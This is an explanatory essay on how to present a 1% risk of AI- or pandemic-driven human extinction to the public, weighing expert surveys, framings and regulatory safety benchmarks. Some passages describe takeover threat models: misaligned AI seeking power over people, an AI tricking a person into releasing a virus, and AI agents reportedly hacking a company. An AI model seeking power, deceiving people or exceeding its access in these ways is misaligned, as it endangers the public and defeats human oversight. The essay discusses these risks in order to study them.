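# How to present a one per cent risk of human extinction to the public: the framings and their costs

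## The one per cent claim and why it sounds strange

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology think both fields carry such a risk, and that it is high enough to require action now. Most people find this idea bizarre when they first hear it, and those who believe it disagree about how to explain it.

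Neel Nanda researches AI safety (how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm). In February 2022 he wrote *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* for readers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. He wanted introductions to the movement to rest on two claims. The first was that AI has at least a 1% chance of "causing human extinction within my lifetime". The second was that biological threats, mainly an engineered pandemic, have at least a 0.1% chance of doing so. He thought either claim gave enough reason to act without any moral philosophy about future generations. He also admitted that "these are really weird claims" and told newcomers that they were right to be sceptical.

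### What the claims amount to

The one per cent figure is a lower bound. Nanda's own estimate for AI was 10–20%, with high uncertainty, but he argued for one per cent because his case needed no more. For biotechnology, he called 0.1% a reasonable lower bound, but warned that it was not his field and that he had thought about it much less. He cited no survey for either figure. Both cover a lifetime, which for a working adult means several decades.

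It is easy to read too much into these claims. Someone who believes the 1% figure still thinks there is a 99% chance that AI will not kill everyone. The claims also do not concern the chatbots now on sale. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "the risk from present models is low" while putting the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. A listener may also accept both of Nanda's claims and still work on something else. He lists climate change, global poverty and factory farming as defensible priorities.

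Nanda called extinction "a really high bar". It means the death of Australian farmers, submarine crews, people in bunkers and people in space. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the word just as literally in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, to mean "like the last human drawing the last breath". With 8.3 billion people alive, a disaster that killed 99% of them would leave 83 million. Nanda thought such a disaster might lead to extinction, but he found the case for near-total death much stronger than the case for total death. He added that the difference mattered little to him personally, since the collapse of civilisation would be bad enough.

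In the summary of his essay, he writes of AI causing "x-risk", short for existential risk, but in the body he writes of "human extinction". Existential risk is the wider term, because it also includes outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. A 1% chance of extinction therefore implies at least a 1% chance of existential catastrophe, but not the reverse.

### How the number compares with expert estimates

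The most familiar figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. In 2023 it asked them how likely progress in AI was to lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because some respondents gave much higher answers than the rest. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

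AI Impacts repeated the exercise in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. On the same question, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. Across three versions of the question, with 1,489 respondents, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Opinion shifted less than the doubled median suggests. The mean rose by only about two points, and if 51% of the pooled answers were 10% or higher, the pooled median only just reaches 10%.

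The survey's sample also has limits. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 for analysis. It thinks staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at such venues. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had already criticised the 2023 edition for how it framed the question. Even if that criticism is wrong, the question combines extinction and disempowerment, so a 10% answer doesn't show how much of the risk belongs to each.

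Forecasters who answer narrower questions give lower numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports AI experts' estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate is 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and 5% and 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid. Extinction on that timescale would be one such catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster can't rate it more likely and would probably rate it much less likely. An expert who expects slow progress could therefore reject Nanda's 1% without being careless or uninformed. The gap between these estimates and the AI Impacts results is partly due to the AI Impacts question, which had no end date and included disempowerment without mass death, and probably partly due to disagreement.

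The word "catastrophic" can refer to something much smaller than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 if business went on as usual. Such outcomes included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is about one person in 8,300 worldwide. A speaker who quotes these figures to support a claim about extinction is citing estimates of a different risk.

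Individual researchers have recently given estimates well above 1%. Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade reached a wide audience in September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, as Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) recounts. Hubinger's figure is a much stronger claim than Nanda's, with ten times the probability over a much shorter period. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, agreed that 10% within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at no less than 10% in a video that month and called the figure "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem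 Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. His private estimate had hardly changed since 2022, but he no longer led with the 1% minimum.

These speakers are a selected group. Nanda's video belongs to a series by the non-profit Palisade Research. In the same series, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, compares humanity's odds to a coin toss. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are over-represented among them.

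Experts' estimates of the risk range from effectively zero, according to the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99%, according to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs clustered around two views of AI, as a tool that people can switch off or as an agent that may come to resist them. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% also thought that people generally overstate those risks. The least worried experts knew the least about the arguments for worry, though the safety researchers knew somewhat less about practical machine learning. The response rate was 10% and the sample included few safety researchers, so the survey is better evidence that the two camps exist than of their size.

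People who ask chatbots this question will probably get answers that vary less than human estimates. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. He suspects that the models largely repeat published human estimates and may convey a consensus that humans do not share.

### Four sources of the strangeness

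The claim sounds strange partly because it has no precedent. People learn what 1% means from events that recur, such as floods or engine failures, and there is no record of human extinctions to count. Hinton said of the risk that "nobody knows how to estimate it" and in the same answer endorsed 10%. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, sees this as a reason for distrust. She told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to proof or disproof to differ from religious ones. Her objection counts against anyone who offers 10% as a measurement. It has less force against the claim that the risk is at least 1%, because anyone who denies that must be more than 99% sure of survival, and has no record to count either.

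The story also resembles fiction. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) noted that some people ignored the risks of very capable machines or "considered [them] science fiction". If defenders of the claim leave the mechanism vague, critics compare them to preachers, but a specific mechanism sounds like a film plot and invites technical objections. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, for example, suggested that a superintelligent system might trick a person into building and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, replied that assembling a pathogen is like building Lego without instructions, and that one misplaced piece ruins the whole.

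The claim also sounds strange because most other people appear calm. "The world is clearly not a place where most smart people believe these!" Nanda wrote, and a newcomer can sensibly treat that calm as evidence against the claim. By 2026 it was weaker evidence than it had been. Half the researchers in the AI Impacts sample gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. In a poll of six Western countries that September, reported in IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 55% and 65% rated the destruction of humanity by AI as at least a moderate risk. Yet people can hold a belief without showing it. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

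Finally, the claim combines a small probability with a loss that has no obvious limit. A 1% chance of losing 8.3 billion lives amounts to 83 million expected deaths. If the count also includes everyone who might ever be born, the total has no clear limit, and almost any probability above zero leads to the same conclusion. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of an enormous outcome seems to oblige someone to accept an absurd demand. Nanda's argument does not depend on counting future people, and 1% is far larger than the probabilities that cause the problem. But listeners who know the problem will still suspect that the argument relies on the same reasoning.

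### Two kinds of framing

A speaker can make the claim sound less strange in two ways. Equivalence framing means stating the same fact in different words or numbers, such as "1 in 100" for "1%". Emphasis framing means choosing which true considerations to put first, which changes the content listeners receive. One speaker might open with the AI agents from OpenAI that hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and another with the death of everyone, and their audiences would leave thinking about different subjects.

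Disputes about how to present the 1% claim are mostly about emphasis. Some apparent rewordings also shift the emphasis, but others change the claim itself. Replacing "extinction" with "catastrophe" changes the event, and therefore the probability, even though it looks like a change of tone. The main framings address different reasons the claim sounds strange.

| Framing | What the speaker does | Strangeness it tries to remove |
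|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient claim | Leaves out moral philosophy and the distant future | Small probability joined to an unlimited loss |
| Ordinary safety question | Judges 1% as people judge the failure of a bridge or an aircraft | Lack of precedent; small probability joined to an unlimited loss |
| Expert warnings and comparisons | Cites researchers, and sets AI beside pandemics and nuclear war | Apparent lack of believers; lack of precedent |
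| Engineered pandemics | Starts from COVID-19 and works up to worse diseases | Lack of precedent; resemblance to fiction |
| Visible harms and incidents | Starts from lost jobs, injured children or escaped AI agents | Resemblance to fiction; lack of precedent |
| Plain statement | Gives the speaker's real estimate and fear, unsoftened | Apparent lack of believers |

Stating the risk plainly is the only framing that leaves extinction seeming as strange as before. It relies on the public seeing that a serious person believes the risk is real.

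## Making the smallest claim that is enough, without moral philosophy

In early 2022, introductions to effective altruism often began with philosophy. Newcomers might learn about longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, before hearing why anyone thought AI was dangerous. Some material presented strong longtermism, the view that this is the overriding priority. Nanda thought this put people off for no benefit. He wanted speakers to argue for his two probabilities first and leave the philosophy for later.

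### Why fewer premises

His reasoning starts from the fact that every premise gives listeners another chance to disagree. Suppose four listeners in five accept any given premise, and they judge each one separately. Then 64% will accept every premise of an argument with two, and 33% will accept every premise of an argument with five. Real listeners may not judge premises separately, since someone who has accepted one odd idea may be readier to accept the next, but an argument that already sounds strange should still have few premises.

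When readers challenged him, Nanda replied that a speaker may get to convince a stranger of only one weird idea, so it should be the one that matters most. Someone who accepts the probabilities will probably want the risks reduced even if they have no opinion about future generations, whereas someone who accepts duties to future generations but thinks AI is harmless will reject most of what the movement recommends.

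The only moral claim the argument needs is that the death of everyone now alive would be extremely bad. Nanda uses himself as an example. He is highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing in them and so counts the happiness of people who might never be born. He has some sympathy for person-affecting views, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. He also cares more about people alive today than about people in the distant future. He says these disagreements with others in the movement have "basically no important implications" for what he does.

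Nanda admits that the listener must still accept one more premise, that it is reasonable to spend a lot on preventing something that probably won't happen anyway. He thinks this is right but allows that a sensible person could disagree.

He designed the argument for an introductory course, or for a conversation of at least ten minutes with someone who is already interested. A newspaper reader gives it much less time, and may not read past the number.

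### The case for the AI claim

Nanda's case for 1% begins with the human brain, which shows that general intelligence is physically possible. Natural selection, a slow and wasteful way to design anything, produced a brain that had to run on little energy and fit through the birth canal. Engineers don't face those limits, so he finds it plausible that they can match the brain, and he sees no reason why machine intelligence should stop at the human level.

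If they succeed, humanity will have created a second intelligent species. Nanda ranks that alongside the invention of agriculture and the Industrial Revolution. He points out that people bear gorillas no particular malice, yet gorillas survive essentially because people want them to. If humans become the less intelligent species, their survival may by default depend on the other species in the same way.

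The gorilla comparison shows why the stakes are high, but not why an AI would act against its makers. Nanda's explanation is that exactly the right goal is notoriously hard to specify, and AI systems often find unexpected ways to achieve the goal they have. A system with a slightly wrong goal might have reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Nanda thinks this is most likely in a system with three properties: superhuman ability at some important tasks, the capacity to make and carry out plans, and an understanding of what it would gain from power over people. He refers readers to a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for the rigorous version of the argument.

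The claim covers only a lifetime, so the argument ends with timing. Nanda thought there was a good chance that language models would reach human-level intelligence as they grew. If they didn't, there was still time for another approach to succeed while he was alive, because AI research was less than 70 years old and each dominant approach had lasted 10 to 30 years.

He calls it "by no means obvious" that all this holds, and he can be that modest because his threshold is only 1%. If the argument has four uncertain steps and a listener gives each a one-in-three chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the product is about 1.2%. But a listener who gives each step a one-in-ten chance gets 0.01%, a hundred times below the threshold, without refuting any of them. The argument can therefore persuade someone who finds each step fairly plausible, but it has little except more detail to offer someone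 who finds each step far-fetched.

Nanda also suggests opening without an estimate of extinction risk, by saying that AI seems extremely important, so people who want to do good should make sure it goes well. He bases this on the growth of computing power. In 2022 he put the doubling time for the computing used in AI systems at 3.4 months, against two years for the number of transistors on a chip, and expected the pace to slow but not stop. Working on AI would then resemble working on computers in the 1990s, when nobody could say exactly how they would change the world but an ambitious person could still influence the result. This argument still holds if the story about power-seeking machines turns out to be wrong. It also covers other dangers, such as a war that starts because events move too fast for diplomacy, though Nanda finds it harder to see these killing everyone. Its weakness is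 that it gives the listener no direction, so a person who learns only that AI will be enormously important might reasonably decide to build it faster.

### Alexander's version

Two months after Nanda, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made nearly the same case in *“Long-termism” vs. “existential risk”* (2022). He had read Nanda's essay, and when a reader pointed out the overlap, he apologised for accidentally plagiarising it.

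Alexander puts the danger in personal terms. He cites a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. For anyone under about 50, he concludes, "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know". He thinks that first asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as themselves is an inefficient way to raise concern about something that could kill them, whether or not the moral claim is true. Cotra's percentages, however, are only for the technology's arrival. Alexander gives no probability that it would then kill people, which Nanda at least tries to estimate.

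He also thinks it is better to talk about existential risk because the audience will then argue about the question that matters most, whether everyone is really likely to die soon. If they hear about longtermism instead, they will argue about whether anyone can predict the effects of their actions on the year 30,000, and they may accuse the speaker of neglecting people who are suffering now.

Alexander has to build an artificial case to make longtermism and a concern only for present people recommend different things. Suppose a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, so someone who counts only present people is indifferent, while a longtermist chooses to prevent the war. But no donor is ever offered a certain way to lift a billion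 people out of poverty, and he concludes that real disagreements of this kind are rare. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about “longtermism”?* brought the same point to newsletter readers outside the movement, arguing that trying to curb existential risk "seems important even without big philosophy ideas".

Neither Nanda nor Alexander wants anyone to hide their reasons. Alexander says that philosophers motivated by longtermism should say so, and Nanda would still teach the philosophy later in a course.

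### Counting only the people alive today

Whether the lives of people alive today are enough to justify action depends partly on arithmetic. A 1% risk of extinction means 83 million expected deaths among the world's 8.3 billion people. Suppose a programme costing $10 billion lowers the risk from 1% to 0.99%. That is a fall of one chance in 10,000, which saves 830,000 lives in expectation, at about $12,000 each.

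That is a good price, though not the best available. Alexander estimated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse was worth 7,000 lives, and that the most effective global health charities could save that many for $30 million, which works out to about $4,300 a life. To match that price, the programme would have to reduce the risk to about 0.97%.

Everything depends on how much risk the money removes.

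| Fall in extinction risk for $10 billion | Expected lives saved, of 8.3 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 percentage points | 83,000 | $120,000 |
| 0.01 percentage points | 830,000 | $12,000 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 8.3 million | $1,200 |
| 1 percentage point | 83 million | $120 |

Nobody has measured which row is right. A sceptic who answered Nanda assumed that $100 billion would cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, the same rate as the second row. Others in the exchange thought a tenth of a point would cost less than $10 billion, and one expected the next $10 billion to remove a full point, with much poorer returns after that. Removing a full point would eliminate a 1% risk entirely, so that last guess makes sense only for someone who thinks the risk is higher than 1%. Nanda guessed that the movement's combined efforts could cut the risk to nine-tenths of its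 original size. Starting from 1%, that would save 8.3 million lives in expectation, but he did not estimate what it would cost.

Some critics doubted that the table should have only positive rows. They pointed out that people in the field disagree about whether much of its research reduces the danger, and that careless work could increase it. A 1% risk that nobody knows how to reduce is a reason to look for a plan, but it doesn't make any particular plan worth funding.

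The sum also treats the disaster as happening today. If it comes in 40 years, many of the 8.3 billion will already have died of something else, and many of the victims will be people not yet born. Someone who counts only people alive now should therefore use a figure below 83 million. Most listeners, though, would include children born next year.

Governments can make a stronger version of the argument, because they already pay far more than charities do to prevent a death. Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, reject one prominent longtermist argument as a guide to public policy because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation for the sake of the future, and a democratic government can't act on that. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, which officials already apply to roads and medicines, is enough to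 show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

The $10 billion programme shows how this works, using round numbers that are not theirs. If the United States counts only its own population of about 340 million, the programme saves 34,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $290,000 each. US regulators commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million. The programme therefore passes the government's test easily, even though it compares poorly with a malaria charity, and it would still pass if it cut the risk by only 0.0003 percentage points. But officials would have to believe the cut is real, and no one could check a cut that small.

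Critics replied that such calculations influence civil servants but do not move voters, and may even repel them. Shulman and Thornley answered that they were proposing a standard for what governments should fund, and that campaigners could use other arguments, including longtermist ones, to get governments to meet it. On that reading, their analysis supports Nanda's claim that the present generation's interests are enough, but does not show that the public will find it persuasive.

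Leaving out future people may change whether a long pause in AI development seems worthwhile. A later critic of Nanda imagined that AI carries a 2% risk of extinction and that a ten-year pause would halve it. The pause would save about 83 million lives in expectation. But if AI would have brought medical advances that prevented all deaths during those years, some 68 million a year, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths. Even a two-year pause would lead to more deaths than it prevented on these assumptions. The assumptions are generous to AI, and if it would have prevented fewer than about 12% of the deaths, the ten-year pause would save more lives than it lost. Nanda agreed that long pauses look much worse to someone who isn't a longtermist. He replied that most people care about their grandchildren and about humanity continuing, even if they have no theory about it, and that safety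 research, testing and regulation involve much less of a trade-off. His two claims support those measures fairly well, but a speaker who wants a long pause needs either a higher probability of extinction or some of the philosophy that Nanda took out.

### MacAskill's reply and the tests of labels

William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, published a book defending longtermism in 2022. In his reply to Alexander, he doubted that existential risk was easier to sell to the public than longtermism. He wrote that many people hate the idea of AI risk and see it as a preoccupation of technology enthusiasts or a doomsday cult. He and most of his colleagues thought AI accounted for most of the danger, so opening with existential risk would in practice mean opening with AI.

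MacAskill also cited message tests by Rethink Priorities. Respondents liked "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" considerably better than "existential risk", and AI came last when they were asked how much governments should prepare for each of about ten dangers. MacAskill thought he could learn little from the ranking of dangers, and he gave no sample sizes. His three best-performing messages don't clearly favour longtermism either. One was about the next generations having a good future. The other two were warnings, one about pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future and one about dangers that listeners' children or grandchildren might face. A reader replied that this looked like evidence for talking about risk.

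Two years later, Rethink Priorities reported more detailed results from three pilot studies in *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (2024). In the study closest to MacAskill's point about labels, researchers divided about 2,100 US adults into three groups, which rated names alone, descriptions alone, or both together. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did well as a name alone, just behind "effective giving" and "high impact giving". "Existential security" did rather badly, and "longtermism" did worst. Descriptions improved people's opinion of most other items, but not of longtermism. People also preferred the name "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism".

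In another pilot, about 1,200 UK adults rated names, each with a description, on a seven-point scale. "AI safety" averaged 6.00, "global catastrophic risk reduction" 5.95 and "longtermism" 4.75. Rethink Priorities estimated that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism. These respondents evidently didn't hate AI as a topic. But public attention to AI had grown a lot since MacAskill wrote, and "AI safety" is a milder phrase than "human extinction".

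The remaining pilot tested that difference in wording. About 1,400 US adults said how much they would like a movement that gave resources to various causes, each of which had a moderate and a more controversial description. The moderate description for AI was about making it safe "through research and regulation", while the controversial one mentioned human extinction. People generally liked the controversial versions less. The gap was large for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds, smaller for AI, and absent for pandemics and climate change.

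Like the earlier tests MacAskill cited, the published tests found that "global catastrophic risk" does well as a label, but they are evidence against his suggestion that longtermism appeals to people at least as much as existential risk. Rethink Priorities warns against relying on them heavily. The samples could reveal only fairly large differences, and each person rated several items, which encourages comparisons that someone reading a single leaflet wouldn't make. The description of longtermism mentioned effects "hundreds or thousands of years away", and a warmer one might have done better. Liking a phrase also doesn't show that someone would believe a probability, and none of the three studies asked anyone to consider a 1% chance of extinction.

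MacAskill's claim that people who know a subject well are bad at guessing how newcomers will react is better supported. Rethink Priorities asked bettors on Manifold, a prediction market, six questions about its results. They got four wrong, mostly because they expected "effective giving" and "effective altruism" to be more popular than AI safety, pandemic preparedness and catastrophic risk.

MacAskill's deeper objection was that means go out of date, so he prefers to promote goals. People persuaded to give up beef for their health, for example, may switch to chicken, which doesn't help an advocate whose real concern was animals. Similarly, people who join the movement because extinction looks close may lose interest if AI progress slows, and may feel misled by it. They may also overlook futures in which everyone survives but AI makes bad values permanent. Some might even decide that AI's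 benefits to themselves outweigh a small risk, and try to speed it up. One of Nanda's critics saw something like this in the history of the AI companies, and thought it plausible that people who accepted only part of the argument about AI risk had founded both DeepMind and OpenAI.

Nanda answered that people have to accept the argument about AI before working on AI risk either way, so starting with longtermism only adds a step. He had met very few people who believed in the danger but chose to work on something else because they didn't care about future generations. He also worried that someone who accepts the danger might hear that the case for working on it depends on caring about 10^30 future people, and decide that the work is not for them. MacAskill concluded that people should promote both ideas and see which caught on.

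### What the short version leaves out

Effective altruists often describe their movement as a question, how to do the most good, and several readers thought Nanda was replacing the question with an answer. Nanda had anticipated this and called it a valid concern. He wrote that a similar simplification in the movement's early years might have produced a campaign against global poverty that never considered AI. He accepted this drawback because he thought AI and engineered pandemics were important enough, and because he was simplifying only the introduction. When readers pressed him, he added that people can learn to follow evidence within one field without constantly comparing fields. He didn't expect anyone to find a cause more than perhaps two to five times as important as AI.

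Readers also objected that Nanda had written as if preventing extinction were the whole movement, leaving out members who work on poverty or animal welfare. He called this fair. In the essay, he apologises to them and says he was addressing organisations that already spend heavily on AI and biotechnology.

Listeners who doubt the probabilities are harder to persuade. If someone thinks the risk from AI is 0.01%, the expected deaths fall from 83 million to 830,000, and a programme that removes the same fraction of the risk for the same money costs $1.2 million per life saved. Nanda concedes that the moral claims he sets aside may matter much more to such a person. Longtermism was useful to speakers because it can make even a small or distant risk seem worth reducing. Without it, the speaker has to persuade the listener that the risk is higher.

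One critic observed that Nanda's minimal case for AI is also longer, taking more than a page, whereas the case for longtermism needs only a few sentences to say that future people matter as much as present ones and that there could be a great many of them. In this critic's experience, newcomers accepted the philosophy easily and hesitated over the facts. Nanda found the opposite when running introductory courses. A newcomer who had just finished an eight-week course agreed with Nanda, saying that the weeks on longtermism had left them doubting whether they belonged in the movement. These are impressions from people who chose to take such courses, so they can't settle which argument the wider public would find easier. In 2022, a grantmaker who wanted much more outreach based on existential risk alone also admitted that few people working full-time on AI or pandemic risk had come to it that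 way, though hardly anyone had tried to recruit them with that argument.

By the end of their exchange, Nanda and the critic who preferred to start with philosophy agreed that a course could include longtermism, as long as it came after the risks and students heard that they could work on the risks without accepting it.

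## Presenting one per cent as an ordinary safety question

Nanda's premise is that it is worth spending a lot to prevent something that probably won't happen. To support it, he points out that even people who have no interest in maximising expected value want bridges and planes to have "safety records far better than 0.1%". A speaker who uses this framing asks listeners to hold AI developers to a standard they already expect of engineers.

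The comparison with safety standards works only if those standards are stricter than 1%. Regulators state them in different units, such as deaths per year or failures per flight hour, so the 1% needs to be converted to the same units first.

### What regulators accept

A 1% risk spread evenly over 50 years is about 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000. Few people who worry about AI think the danger is that even. If the whole 1% fell within one decade, the risk would be about 1 in 1,000 a year during that decade.

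Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on the chemical and oil installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, whose risk ministers had judged just tolerable. Over 50 years, 1 in 5,000 a year adds up to about 1%, so a speaker can fairly say that a plant with a 1% chance of killing 50 or more people in that time is at the edge of what the regulator will accept.

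Inspectors extended the limit to larger disasters at chemical sites in HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, by assuming that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. For 8.3 billion deaths, that rule would allow one extinction every 830 billion years, about 60 times the age of the universe. The rule wasn't designed for such a case, and HSE doubts that its criterion applies even to a burst dam.

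HSE also limits the risk to any one person. The limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year for a member of the public who bears a risk "in the wider interest of society", and 1 in 1,000 for workers. HSE treats an annual risk of one in a million as broadly acceptable. Most activities carry risks far below the upper limits. In the late 1990s, for example, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain.

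American nuclear policy is stricter. In a non-binding policy statement, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, says a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of sudden accidental death. Lecture notes by Kadak (2008) put this limit at 5 in 10 million a year.

In aviation, guidance from the US regulator, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, requires that any failure condition that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, have a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour or less. No single fault may cause such a failure. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the number dates from when aircraft systems were causing about four accidents in every 10 million flying hours, and regulators wanted fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft had about 100 ways to fail fatally and divided the allowance among them, which gave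 each a limit of one in a billion.

Bridges fit Nanda's comparison less well. The US design code aims for a 2 in 10,000 chance that a structural member, such as a girder, will fail during a 75-year design life, according to the FHWA, the federal highway agency. A whole bridge is safer than that, because neighbouring girders can take up the load. But ASPIRE's *AASHTO LRFD* (2008), a column in a bridge engineering magazine, reports that some short bridges have member failure rates as high as 6 in 100 and that engineers don't consider them unsafe. The code's writers chose the 2 in 10,000 target because existing bridges had roughly that failure rate and seemed safe enough.

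Insurance regulators accept much larger risks. European Union rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

| Standard | Limit | A 1% risk over 50 years, in the same unit | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year | 2 |
| UK: accident killing 50 or more at an industrial site | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 |
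| US: sudden death of a nuclear plant's neighbour | 1 in 2 million a year | 1 in 5,000 a year | 400 |
| US: failure of one bridge member | 1 in 5,000 over 75 years | 1 in 67 over 75 years | 75 |
| US: one type of catastrophic aircraft failure | 1 in a billion per flight hour | 23 in a billion per hour | 23 |
| EU: failure of an insurer | 1 in 200 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year | 0.04 |

A 1% risk of extinction is at or above every limit here that concerns deaths or structures, though sometimes by less than the framing suggests. In the aviation row, the hourly rate of extinction risk is 23 times the limit for one type of failure, but only about a quarter of the original target for all of an aircraft's systems combined. Someone who spent 50 years in the air on aircraft that just met that target would have a 4% chance of a fatal accident. A 1% risk sounds outrageous for a plane largely because a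 flight lasts only a few hours.

### The risk of dying on the road

Most listeners know more about driving than about safety regulation. *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or roughly 1 in 9,300 of a population of about 340 million. An extinction risk of 1 in 5,000 a year is nearly twice as high.

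Over a lifetime the two risks are closer. The National Safety Council's *Your odds of dying from an accidental opioid overdose* puts an American's chance of dying in a motor-vehicle crash at 1 in 101. The Council's *Odds of Dying* explains that these lifetime odds are for a person born in 2024, so they cover nearly 80 years rather than 50. A speaker can say that, at Nanda's minimum, AI is about as likely to kill an American as a car crash. The comparison makes 1% feel real, but it may also make the risk feel acceptable, since most Americans drive.

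The match between the two numbers also hides how differently people arrive at them. Road agencies count deaths and can see within months whether the risk is changing. FOX 9's *Minnesota traffic deaths rise in first half of 2026* (2026) reported that, by autumn 2026, NHTSA had estimated 16,750 deaths for the first half of the year, 2.5% fewer than a year earlier. The extinction figure is a judgement, and a year without extinction provides almost no evidence of whether it is right.

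Road deaths are also largely independent of one another, so a similar number of people die each year and a country can plan for them. With a 1% extinction risk, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everybody does. A crash also leaves survivors to bury the dead, sue the manufacturer and redesign the junction, while extinction would leave none. Insurance depends on both independence and survivors, because it pays the few people who are harmed with money collected from the many who are unharmed.

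These last two differences make extinction worse than the road comparison implies, at least for anyone who cares whether humanity continues. Safety regulators have no settled way to count this additional harm. HSE lists the fear of irreversibly affecting future generations among the concerns that have no generally agreed weighting.

### The plane that may crash

The best-known version of this framing appeared in a March 2023 *New York Times* essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. They asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half the engineers who built it had said it had a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. They then wrote that half of the more than 700 AI researchers surveyed in 2022 had put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI at 10% or more. Harris and Raskin used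 the same image in a widely watched talk that month.

The survey was an earlier edition of the AI Impacts poll. AI Impacts contacted about 4,270 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. It did not ask all of them every question. The 10% median came from a question about extinction or disempowerment caused by a human inability to control advanced AI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out soon afterwards that only 162 people answered that question, so the "half" was about 81 people.

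Another group of 149 answered a broader question about extinction or disempowerment from AI of any kind, and their median was 5%. The broader question should have produced the higher number, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Different people answered the two questions, so chance may explain the reversal. The narrower question may also have raised estimates by bringing a specific story to mind.

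Harari, Harris and Raskin therefore chose the more alarming of two similar results and implied that more than 700 people had given it. Their claim has since become easier to defend, because about half of the researchers in the much larger 2024 sample gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. However, most of those researchers did not build the leading systems either.

The plane comparison also has weaknesses. Aircraft engineers who warn of a crash can draw on test results and accident records. A passenger who stays off the plane loses little, because they can take a later flight, whereas refusing AI might mean giving up new medicines. But a passenger chooses whether to board, and nobody has asked most of the people whom AI might kill, so the comparison suits an argument about consent better than one about the size of the risk.

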